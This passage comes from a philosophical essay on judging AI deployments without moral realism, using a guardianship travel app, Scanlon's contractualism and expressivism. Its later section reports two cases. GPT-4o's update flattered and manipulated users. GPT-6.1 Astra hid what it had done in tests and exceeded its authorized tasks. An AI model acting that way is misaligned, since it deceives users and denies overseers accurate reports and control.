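The floor does not require moral realism. Kazeev and Phan describe its basis as "an objectivity of means, not of ends". Nearly everyone needs accurate information and predictable rules, whatever they are trying to achieve. Developers can also check each part of the floor against something other than people's preferences, using tests that a relativist could accept. They can test accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself treats as probable, and lawfulness against how predictably and impersonally institutions apply their rules.

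She could also ask why these particular tests should be non-negotiable. Kazeev and Phan admit that the choice of tests depends on a tradition. They reply that most AI developers already accept the tests, and that the tests express what people, on reflection, want from AI. But efficient means serve bad ends as well as good ones. Accurate information about train times helps a guardian stop his sister from leaving as much as it helps her leave. We would have to judge a deployment's ends too before concluding that the floor makes it acceptable, and the floor leaves most of that judgment to local values.

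The table applies the floor to case B, in a country whose law gives guardians authority over their adult relatives' travel.

| Part of the floor | When the app would fail | Does it fail in case B? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It does not achieve the user's goal | No, if the user is the guardian |
| Accuracy | It gives false information, such as exaggerated risks of travel | No |
| Honesty | It misleads guardians or relatives | No |
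| Lawfulness | It helps people to break or evade the law, or to exercise arbitrary power | Probably not, but a critic could argue that it does |

The lawfulness requirement leaves some room for argument because Kazeev and Phan mean the rule of law, not just obedience to existing statutes. Under the rule of law, predictable rules apply to everybody and officials cannot enforce them selectively. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that some statutes are unjust, and they say that AI should not help users convert intelligence into arbitrary power. A guardian who can refuse any request for any reason, with one tap, seems to have arbitrary power over his sister, so a critic could say that the app violates the floor even though the law permits it.

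This is probably the best case for rejecting the app on grounds of lawfulness, but it has two weaknesses. First, Kazeev and Phan are mainly concerned with how legal institutions apply rules, so the critic would need to extend the principle from officials to families. Many people would resist this, since parents also decide many things at their own discretion. Second, a law that gives every guardian the same discretion is itself general and predictable, although the relatives can predict only who will decide, not what he will decide.

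And if the objection is to arbitrariness, the company could answer it without giving the relatives any more freedom. Suppose the law and the app both adopted a published rule that no relative may travel more than five kilometres without a guardian, with no exceptions. Nobody could then complain of selective enforcement, but an adult who used to get permission for two trips a year would now get none. Lawfulness in this sense therefore supports repairing the app by making its decisions more consistent. Someone who thinks the adults should be free to leave has to appeal to the value of their freedom, which is not part of the floor.

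Kazeev and Phan face the same difficulty with one of their own examples. They report that hitting children at home remains lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so the law alone cannot explain why an AI system there should not recommend it. They can appeal to competence, because evidence that physical punishment harms children's development counts against it as a way to raise them well. But a parent whose goal is immediate obedience may find that it works. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, and that people can legitimately disagree about which contested goals to choose. They also allow safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs, and a critic of the app could appeal to such a limit. The critic would then need an account of harm that includes confining a contented adult.

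The floor is more useful to a critic when the law protects the relatives. Suppose the law lets any adult travel freely, but most people in the community ignore it, and guardians routinely pay station clerks to turn their relatives away. An app that arranged the payments would fit local norms and please its users but clearly violate the floor. Kazeev and Phan could reject it without claiming that everyone in the community was morally mistaken. If parliament then authorized clerks to enforce guardians' decisions, the relatives would still be unable to board the trains, but the objection from lawfulness would largely disappear.

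## Criticism without realism: agreement, construction and expressed attitudes

A critic can argue that the relatives should be free to board the trains because they have a strong objection to the rule that keeps them at home, and nobody has an equally strong objection to abolishing it. This argument does not require her to claim that freedom is good regardless of what anyone thinks. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon builds a moral theory on comparisons of this kind. He holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.

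Scanlon's theory is a form of contractualism, which explains right and wrong by what people could agree to, whether or not they have agreed to it. Scanlon imagines people who all want principles that the others can accept, and asks what each of them could reasonably refuse. They can object only on their own behalf, so they can't appeal to the good of a tradition or the total happiness of a group. Their objections must also rest on what anyone in the same position would have reason to want, so one guardian's unusual taste for giving orders counts for little.

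### Comparing complaints in case B

Guardians without an app could still refuse permission by telephone, so the relatives mostly object to guardianship itself. We can therefore start with a principle that permits guardians to decide whether capable adults in their families may travel. The table shows the burdens that people in different positions would bear under that principle and under one that forbids guardians to decide.

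| Person | Burden if guardians may decide | Burden if they may not |
|---|---|---|
| Relative who wants to leave | Cannot take a job elsewhere, visit friends or move away without permission | None |
| Relative who is content at home | Cannot leave if she changes her mind | None, since she can still stay and ask for advice |
| Guardian who fears for his sister's safety | None | Worry, since he can warn her but not stop her |
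| Guardian who wants obedience | None | Loss of authority over another adult |
| Neighbour who believes in supervision | None | None of his own |

The relative who wants to leave has the strongest complaint against guardianship, and the worried guardian probably has the strongest complaint against forbidding it. His worry is real and may last for years. He could ask his sister to call when she arrives, but she can do nothing about her confinement unless he agrees. The risks he worries about are also risks to her, and she has at least as much reason as he does to avoid them. So she can reasonably reject the principle that permits guardianship, and he can't reasonably reject the one that forbids it.

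A guardian might object that he would be disgraced if his sister travelled alone. This could be a heavy burden, because neighbours may shun him or refuse to do business with him. But Scanlon assesses a principle by asking what would happen if people generally accepted it. If everyone accepted that guardians may not decide whether their sisters travel alone, the neighbours would have no reason to hold him responsible for where his sister goes, and most of the disgrace would disappear.

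The same test can be applied to a principle that lets companies sell tools for guardianship. The relatives can complain that the app makes it easier to refuse them and keep track of them, while a company barred from selling it loses one of the many products it could make. But a relative could also complain about a ban if she has to wait three days for an answer by telephone and the app would get her one in a minute without any more refusals. As long as guardianship continues, the ban would keep her waiting. The test therefore gives a clearer result for guardianship than for the app. To reject the app, a critic also needs evidence that it increases refusals or makes guardianship harder to end.

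In the variant of case B, none of the adults at home objects. The arrangement can still fail Scanlon's test, because anyone has reason to want to be able to leave in case she changes her mind. But people sometimes have good reason to let others decide for them, as when someone gives a friend her car keys before a party. A principle that let adults appoint a guardian and dismiss him at any time would probably pass the test.

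*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces the goals. The app would count as consented guidance only if it had a button that let a relative dismiss her guardian. Many people in the community would probably say, rightly, that such a button would end guardianship.

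The complaints in case A are weaker. A user's brother may miss her calls, but a principle that required people to telephone their relatives would burden everyone. However, Scanlon considers what happens when everyone is free to act in a certain way, so a woman whose friends all prefer the chatbot can complain about losing all of them. The company could reply that her friends may choose how to spend their time, and that it owes its users only a fair warning of how the habit tends to develop. That reply would fail if the company had designed the chatbot to draw people away from their friends, because users have little reason to accept a principle that permits this.

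### Many small benefits against one large burden

Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time and does not add them up. In his best-known example, an accident has trapped Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the staff should free him at once, however many people are watching.

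Anyone who adds up benefits has to ask how many viewers there are. In case B, suppose confinement harms one relative by 100 units a year and the app benefits each guardian by half a unit. If we add these up, 201 guardians are enough to justify confining her, but on Scanlon's test no number is enough.

But the same method seems to rule out things almost everyone accepts. Imagine a navigation app that saves ten million drivers ten minutes a week each but causes one driver's death a year. The dead driver's complaint is far stronger than any other driver's complaint about losing ten minutes a week. If the strongest complaint decided the matter, the company would have to withdraw the app, and few widely used technologies would remain in use.

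One reply is to compare complaints before anyone knows who will die. Each driver then accepts a risk of one in ten million in return for almost nine hours a year, which most drivers have reason to do. This does not help defend the travel app, because the relatives know from the start that they will bear the burden. But the reply may permit too much. Suppose a lottery chose one person in ten million for lifelong confinement, to make life slightly more convenient for the rest. Everyone could have accepted the risk in advance, but the person chosen would still seem to have a serious complaint.

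In his 1998 book, Scanlon thinks the probability of harm affects how much care people have to take, but he does not discount a complaint because the harm was unlikely. A principle that permits useful but risky activities, provided people take reasonable precautions, can be justified because forbidding all such activities would burden everyone heavily. Under that principle, the navigation company would have to look for dangerous routes and correct them. It is hard to think of an equivalent precaution for the travel app, since refusing permission is one of its purposes.

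Another approach gives some weight to weak claims without adding them together. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness to argue that people should respect claims in proportion to their strength, and makes a case for some randomness in such decisions. If a relative's claim were ten times as strong as her guardian's, a weighted lottery would give the app a one in eleven chance of deployment. Such a lottery might be a fair way to allocate a scarce medicine that several patients need. Using one in case B would mean accepting that the guardian has some claim to his sister's obedience, which the critic denies.

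Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest ways for developers to protect people with strong complaints. Even if most users would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, developers could give copyright holders a veto, on the ground that the holders can reasonably reject what the majority wants. When developers ask people to judge harm, they could choose those it would affect most, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against confusing such rules, which are only means, with the standard they serve. The warning matters in case B, where a guardian who minded his sister leaving more than she minded staying could use a veto for the strongest objector to keep her at home.

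### Fair principles and overlapping consensus

People who disagree about morality may also disagree about how bad a burden is. Gabriel therefore looks for principles to govern AI that they could accept without settling their other differences. He borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for a particular subject, each for their own religious or philosophical reasons. One person may support a right to bodily safety because she thinks life is sacred, and another because the right reduces suffering.

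Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus of this kind. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) develop the proposal in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. They point out that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and that later agreements drew on more countries after decolonisation. They also cite support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

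Prabhakaran and colleagues answer the charge that these rights are culturally relative with Jack Donnelly's phrase "relative universality". On this view, human rights are a minimal response to values that many cultures share and to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western governments have sometimes used talk of rights for their own ends, but reply that people have also used it against authoritarian regimes and in anti-colonial movements. They also respond to the objection that rights leave out collective goods and distributive justice, saying that respecting rights is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

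This gives a critic of the travel app a specific standard. Under Article 13 of the Universal Declaration, everyone has the right to freedom of movement within the borders of each state. Human rights doctrine mainly concerns how states treat individuals, as Gabriel notes. A guardian might therefore say that it does not apply to families, but the state is also involved if the law requires his consent before his sister can travel. Prabhakaran and colleagues also cite the United Nations' guiding principles for business, which make companies responsible for identifying, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights. Under these principles, the company could not defend the app by pointing out that only guardians press the button.

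The consensus may be weaker than it looks. Gabriel discusses a study of 84 codes of AI ethics that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these principles meant and whom they applied to. The largest share of the codes came from companies, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. In case B, a guardian and his sister could both sign a statement against harm, even though he thinks travelling alone is harmful and she thinks being kept at home is.

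### Choosing without knowing one's place

Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their social position or moral beliefs. He thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst off.

The veil leaves open which rule people should use to choose. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that people who maximised expected utility, and thought themselves equally likely to be anyone, would choose as utilitarians do. In the community described earlier, 100 guardians each gain 1 from the app, 50 relatives each lose 3, and 600 neighbours each gain 0.1. The average gain is 10/750, or about 0.013, so someone who chose by expected utility would accept the app. Someone who wanted to make the worst position as good as possible would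 reject it, because the worst position is −3 with the app and 0 without it.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested how people choose principles in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who did not know what position they would occupy chose principles that prioritised the worst-off more often than those who did, and were more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. The difference came from greater attention to fairness, not from political views or attitudes to risk. But an experimenter cannot hide people's upbringing from them. Neuman observes that a wealthy person behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy, and a guardian in such a study would presumably still believe in guardianship.

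Rawls thought his parties would give basic liberties priority over gains in welfare. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) accordingly proposes that developers and deployers ensure that an AI system does not threaten anyone's basic liberties. If freedom to travel is such a liberty, a deployer could not make up for one relative's loss of it with benefits to other people. But Rawls originally suggested thinking of the parties as heads of families. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that this ignores justice within the family. In case B, it would let the guardians choose for their sisters, so the veil protects the relatives only if each of them is a party in her own right.

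Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply these ideas to what alignment means. They criticise proposals to align AI with human intentions, or to make it helpful, honest and harmless, for giving too little guidance and for ignoring the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. They argue that AI should instead be aligned with whatever principles a fair process would produce. On this view, if no fair process would produce a principle that permits the app in case B, the critic can deny that the app is aligned after all, however well it serves guardians. She can also reject it, since no adjustment would make it acceptable to the relatives.

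All of these approaches assume that people are free and equal. Gabriel states this assumption explicitly, and argues in a 2022 essay that egalitarian norms of justice apply to certain AI deployments, which must therefore meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. The criticism is therefore still external for a guardian who thinks his sister is not his equal, as it was when the preferentist appealed to equality.

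### What makes a role acceptable

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning an AI system with the standards of its social role, and they think preference training often does this. When labellers judge which reply is more helpful or truthful, they are usually assessing how good it is as an assistant's reply rather than which one they would personally like to receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good general-purpose assistant does not assume it knows what a user wants or which option is best in a hard choice. It gives the user's values priority over passing requests, and it respects other people, so it might refuse to harm someone directly.

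Standards for a role can determine how well someone performs it without showing that anyone should perform it. A good forger, for example, uses the right paper. An assistant that serves a guardian well might answer requests promptly, remind him of his sister's reasons for travelling, and word his refusals tactfully. A company could meet all these standards in case B, and a critic would still object that nobody should have such an assistant.

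She could appeal to the general standard against harming others to reject the role itself, but the guardians deny that supervision is harmful. She would do better to appeal to the requirement that everyone concerned negotiate the standards, because the relatives would then help decide whether there should be guardians' assistants at all. The result would depend on where the negotiations start. The table shows what a guardian and his sister might gain or lose compared with a life without supervision.

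| Arrangement | Guardian | Sister |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0 | 0 |
| Supervision by telephone | 3 | −3 |
| App that guarantees a reply within an hour | 4 | −2 |

If they start from supervision by telephone, both gain 1 from the app and have reason to agree to it. If they start from no supervision, the sister loses 2 and has reason to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that mutual benefit may be enough if the parties bargain from an originally fair position, but they favour the more demanding standard that developers justify a system's goals to each stakeholder "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". Under either standard, the sister's willingness to accept the app as an improvement on the telephone would not show that the deployment was fair.

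Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating have bad values, the procedure may endorse those values, which is one reason they prefer a fixed floor. Their objection is serious for any process that asks people what they will accept. A meeting of guardians could approve the app unanimously, and relatives who grew up under supervision might vote for it too.

A contractualist can reply that Scanlon's test concerns what people could reasonably reject, regardless of what they actually accept. This answers the objection but makes the test harder to apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, to avoid the burden of real negotiations, developers could align AI with norms that people would hypothetically agree on. A model trained on the community's past bargains might predict that everyone would agree to the app, but even an accurate prediction would not show whether a relative could reasonably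 refuse.

Another objection to this reply is that if the sister can reasonably reject guardianship because it confines her, it seems that the confinement makes it wrong and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing. Scanlon can answer that the agreement determines how her complaint counts against other people's, which explains why she doesn't have to show that her loss exceeds the combined convenience of 201 guardians. But the agreement doesn't show that being confined is worse than being worried, and a critic has to judge that for herself.

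*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) proposes relying more on accountability. Public health officials and car designers make controversial decisions that people usually seem to have good reason to accept. According to the paper, this is because democratic institutions indirectly oversee the decisions and the decision-makers can give reasonable justifications that people can contest. A guardian who refuses with one tap gives no justification. The company could make him write one and let his sister appeal, which would be a real improvement. But if he writes that a sister should obey her brother, whoever hears the appeal has to decide whether that is a reasonable justification to give an adult.

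### Thick models of value

Perhaps AI systems could at least represent the reasons on each side. Philosophers call concepts such as cruelty and loyalty "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which would record what people value, why they value it, and how their values support one another. For example, someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible. A list of preferences leaves out such reasons, and Edelman and colleagues think that unstructured written principles are not much better.

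In case A, such a model might help the company see what has gone wrong. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric on a platform, then a count of daily users and finally quarterly revenue. A developer with a good account of what people mean by connection could notice that chatbot use was rising while connection was falling. In case B, the model could distinguish a relative who stays at home because she values her family from one who stays out of fear.

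This helps an internal critic more than an external one. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling people what to say. Their models would limit what can count as a value but leave open which values people should endorse. A guardian could explain that obedience holds families together and that family life is part of a good life. His values would then have the right structure, and the model would represent them alongside his sister's.

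Edelman and colleagues also argue that preference models make the rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary change in what people want, when it was progress. A record of people's reasons would show that the change was not arbitrary. But to call it progress, we have to think that the reasons for universal dignity were better than the elaborate justifications that slavery's defenders gave. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

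### Street's constructivism and the coherent tyrant

So far the critic has assumed that some reasons are better than others. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon defends this assumption as a realist about reasons, although he explains right and wrong by agreement. Sharon Street, who used evolution to challenge realism, wants to do without it. In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), she argues that something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

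Street's view therefore allows people to be wrong about their reasons, sometimes badly. As on Harman's view, a guardian is mistaken by his own standards if he wants what is good for his sister but refuses her permission to travel because he wrongly thinks the journey is dangerous.

Another guardian may value his own authority above everything else and have no false beliefs. His refusal survives scrutiny because nothing else he values counts against it. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Street considers a more extreme figure, Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to maximise other people's suffering. She accepts that such a person would have reason to torture people and would make no mistake in doing so. She adds that he would be very unlike any human being we know, since real tyrants nearly always have other values that conflict with their cruelty.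 The rest of us would still have every reason to stop him.

Some constructivists try to avoid this result. Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) argues that everyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. In outline, her argument runs:

1. People need reasons to act, and they get them from identities they value, such as being a brother or a doctor.
2. They need identities of this kind because they are human beings who have to reflect before they act.
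3. Anyone who treats an identity as a source of reasons must therefore value his own humanity.
4. Reasons are not private, so he must value other people's humanity as well.

If this is right, even the guardian who seems most coherent is inconsistent when he treats his sister's choices as worthless. Critics have questioned step 4 in particular. The guardian may admit that his own choices matter to him because he is human, and that his sister's matter to her for the same reason, without seeing why hers should matter to him. Street thinks that merely being someone who values things doesn't commit a person to any substantive values.

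Her view would also affect Scanlon's test. He can say that anyone has reason to want to be free to leave, including the adults in the variant who want to stay. If Street is right, whether they have that reason depends on what else each of them values. An adult whose values all support obedience may have no reason to want that freedom, and so no complaint against the app. To make the contractualist case against the app in the variant, a critic therefore needs either realism about reasons or evidence that these adults also value things that obedience denies them. The critic needs neither in the basic version, where some relatives already want to leave.

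### Blackburn's quasi-realism

Street's critic has her own reasons to oppose the coherent guardian but cannot say that he has made a mistake. Simon Blackburn thinks that an anti-realist can say so. He is an expressivist, which means he holds that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe a special kind of fact. In *Spreading the Word* (1984) and later books, he tries to show that people whose moral judgements express attitudes can still speak of moral truth, knowledge and error, a project he calls quasi-realism.

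Blackburn argues that an expressivist need not think confinement is wrong only because people disapprove of it. He discusses the claim that kicking dogs would be wrong whatever we thought about it, and treats it as a moral claim like any other. Someone who makes it imagines a world where everybody approves of kicking dogs, and expresses her disapproval of the kicking that goes on there. She disapproves because kicking hurts the dogs, which would still be true in that world. An anti-realist can likewise say that confining capable adults would be wrong even if everyone approved, including the adults themselves.

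Expressivists also have to explain moral arguments. A critic of the company might reason as follows:

1. It is wrong to confine capable adults.
2. If it is wrong to confine capable adults, it is wrong to sell an app for doing so.
3. So it is wrong to sell the app.

The argument is plainly valid. But accepting step 2 does not express disapproval of confinement, since a defender of guardianship could accept it too. So if the meaning of "wrong" is to express disapproval, it is unclear what the word means in step 2. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem. In 1984, Blackburn suggested that statements like step 2 express an attitude towards combinations of attitudes. On this view, someone who accepts step 2 disapproves of condemning confinement while tolerating the sale. If she does both anyway, she has the combination of attitudes she disapproves of.

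Critics replied that this would be a moral failing, not a logical one, as when someone disapproves of gossip but gossips. Blackburn later gave a different account, based on the commitments people take on when they accept a conditional. Philosophers still debate whether expressivists can fully explain such arguments. The company's critics can use the argument however that debate ends, because both realists and expressivists treat it as valid.

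Andy Egan's "Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error" (2007) raises a problem that bears more directly on the guardians. On Blackburn's account, to think that one might be wrong is to think that one's attitudes could change if one improved them, for instance by becoming better informed or more sympathetic. Suppose the guardian's belief in obedience would survive every change that he would count as an improvement. The critic can still say he is mistaken, because she disapproves of his outlook. But if her own belief in freedom would also survive every change that she counts as an improvement, then on Egan's reading she cannot make sense of being mistaken herself. She seems entitled to a confidence about herself that she denies to him. Blackburn has replied that she can still admit that her idea of improvement may be faulty. That is sensible, but it is less clear what the admission means if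 there is no standard outside her attitudes.

The critic already has reasons against the deployment. The relatives are capable adults, some want jobs elsewhere, and the app helps other people stop them. Quasi-realism explains how she can cite these facts and call the deployment wrong without being a realist, which removes an objection to her criticism but adds no reasons to it. It also does not give her a ground that would show a coherent guardian that he is mistaken by standards he must accept. He can use the same theory to say that it would be wrong for his sister to leave without permission, even if everyone approved of her going.

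## Deployments that were refused or withdrawn, and the grounds given

Companies, legislatures and professional bodies have refused or withdrawn systems without first settling whether values are objective. The reasons they give are usually brief and often follow from more than one account of value.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The updated model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly candid account of how this happened.

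Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the existing version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the update, and it did well on most automated tests. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model and judge how it behaves, thought it felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

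OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Preference data therefore helped to produce the behaviour and then to justify releasing it. The data favoured the version that OpenAI came to regard as worse, even though preference data are supposed to be good at comparing two versions of a system.

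One of OpenAI's reasons for the withdrawal was that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI was applying a standard it had already published, so this is an internal criticism, which a relativist or conventionalist can make as easily as anyone else.

OpenAI also mentioned mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. These grounds concern users' interests, however users rated the responses. A realist can accept them as stated, and so can a preferentist who counts informed preferences. For example, a man who leaves his job because a chatbot praised his business plan would probably have preferred to hear about the plan's flaws. The experiments on flattering chatbots suggest that his rating on the day might not have shown this preference.

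OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a third reason, which is that a single default "can't capture every preference" when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The obvious remedy for that problem is to let users choose, which would allow those who enjoy flattery to turn it on. Offering that setting would be a mistake if flattery harms users.

Whichever reason mattered most, this was a repair. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and ChatGPT remained in use throughout.

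OpenAI later retired GPT-4o itself, against some users' wishes. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, and some described losing a companion.

A preferentist has to weigh a few strong preferences against many weak ones. Suppose one user in a thousand loses 50 units when a model is retired, and each of the other 999 gains 0.1 because engineers can concentrate on newer models. The net gain is 99.9 − 50 = 49.9, which favours retirement. Someone who compared complaints one person at a time, as Scanlon does, would give more weight to the user who loses 50. But requiring companies to run every product for as long as anyone was attached to it would also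 burden them heavily. Perhaps users could reasonably insist on fair notice and some help in moving to another model.

A critic of the chatbot in case A cannot treat this retirement as a precedent, because OpenAI's stated reason was low usage, not that people had become too attached. The protests also raise a difficulty for her. Two years after a companion chatbot is released, the outside option for a user who has stopped calling his friends is life after losing it, which may be considerably worse than life before it existed. Her case for refusing the chatbot at the start is therefore stronger than her case for withdrawing it suddenly.

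### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

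Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Customers might still have wanted it for that reason, but it could also carry on without permission and use outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

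An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whose losses count. Suppose an older model completes 80 of every 100 tasks and exceeds its authority once, while a newer one completes 92 and exceeds its authority four times. The customer gains 1 from each completed task and loses 2 each time a model exceeds its authority.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Value to customers | 80 − 2 = 78 | 92 − 8 = 84 |
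| Value if each overstep also costs outsiders 10 | 78 − 10 = 68 | 84 − 40 = 44 |

A company that counted only its customers would release the newer model, and one that counted all affected parties would keep the older one.

OpenAI's stated reasons do not depend on any disputed account of value, though, and a realist has no reason to disagree with them. A model that exceeds its instructions misses the simplest alignment target. Users generally want an assistant to respect their limits and tell them what it has done on their behalf. Most societies also have norms against lying about one's work, and a user could reasonably reject a principle that let an assistant mislead them.

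After the decision, OpenAI kept working to fix the underlying model, and it never suggested that people should do without a model of this kind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later.

### Practices that European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits companies and public bodies from selling or using AI for certain purposes, including some kinds of social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school for anything other than medical or safety reasons. The Act allows most of the systems it regulates if providers meet certain conditions.

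The legislators gave their grounds in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. They wrote that the prohibited practices "contradict Union values", among them human dignity, freedom and equality. A relativist could give the same reason, because it appeals to the values of a particular political community. The recitals also refer to fundamental rights, which a contractualist might defend as principles that people with different beliefs could accept. A realist might say that the practices are wrong everywhere and that the Union has recognised this.

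Under Article 5, an employer cannot use the system to monitor his staff's moods just because he wants to. The staff's agreement doesn't create an exception either, partly because legislators were concerned about the imbalance of power at work and in education. The situation resembles the variant of case B in which everyone approves of the app. An employee who depends on her employer for income may agree to monitoring because she sees no realistic way to refuse.

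The legislators also doubted that AI can reliably infer emotions, partly because people express them differently across cultures and situations. Better technology could answer that objection. But an accurate system might worsen the imbalance of power, since employees could no longer keep their feelings to themselves. The prohibition therefore rests partly on a reason to reject these systems even if they become accurate.

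Article 5 would not clearly prohibit either case. It covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. If the users in case A enjoy talking to the chatbot, their isolation alone would not meet these conditions. In case B, the guardian's button does not manipulate anybody. A critic would have to look to other laws, such as those that protect freedom of movement.

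From 2 December 2026, an amendment adds AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the prohibitions. A system that makes these images usually does more harm the better it works, because a more convincing image is worse for the person who never agreed to it. A preferentist who counts only users' preferences has no objection to such a system. One who also counts the preferences of those affected can object, but must explain why the preferences of many users could not outweigh those of the person pictured. A contractualist can answer more directly that this person's complaint is far stronger than any one user's complaint about going without the image.

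Sexual images of children who do not exist are harder for both of them, because the images show no identifiable child. They could argue that such material may encourage abuse or make real victims harder to find. A realist could say that producing it is wrong regardless of these effects.

### Suppliers and professions that refuse

In 2020, the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing execution chambers or cells for prolonged solitary confinement. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) offers this as a model for people who work on AI. The ban followed a campaign that the architect Raphael Sperry started in 2003. He and his colleagues argued that the quality of a prison's design is secondary when the people inside should not be there.

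The clients were public authorities, and many voters in the states concerned supported the death penalty. A preferentist could therefore object to the execution chambers only by counting prisoners' preferences heavily enough to outweigh the public's. A conventionalist can say that the ban has bound architects since 2020 because the profession now has a rule, but she has a harder time explaining what Sperry was right about during the 17 years before that. A contractualist can object to solitary confinement because it causes severe psychological damage, which United Nations officials have compared to torture. Execution is more contested, since its defenders claim that murderers have lost the right to object.

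Prospect also describes a refusal in AI research. Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was on a team that hoped to improve algorithms for recommending whether courts should release defendants before trial. Conversations with community organisers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would support an unjust system. The team rejected that deployment and modelled the judges instead. It built a tool, which its original clients had presumably not asked for, to estimate the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

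An AI system can also meet its target by producing a terrible outcome. Prospect describes a system in Los Angeles that matched homeless people with housing and encouraged them to document illegal drug use, because this made them more eligible for help. The police could easily obtain this information, and if they used it to arrest someone, the system still recorded a success because it classed jail as "secure housing". Developers could fix that definition, but the fix wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to collecting the information at all, or to making homeless people compete for help by proving how badly off they are.

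A supplier can also refuse particular uses while continuing to serve the customer. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use of its AI, but Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of people in the United States or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. But he objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that current AI was not reliable enough, and he accepted that such weapons might become important for national defence.

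The objection to weapons was closer to a call for repair, since a sufficiently reliable system would meet it. The objection to surveillance was a rejection of the use itself, because greater accuracy would not resolve it. The surveillance objection was also an internal criticism, since an American company was appealing to values its government claims to share. The department could reply that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do.

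### Limited, justified and modifiable risk

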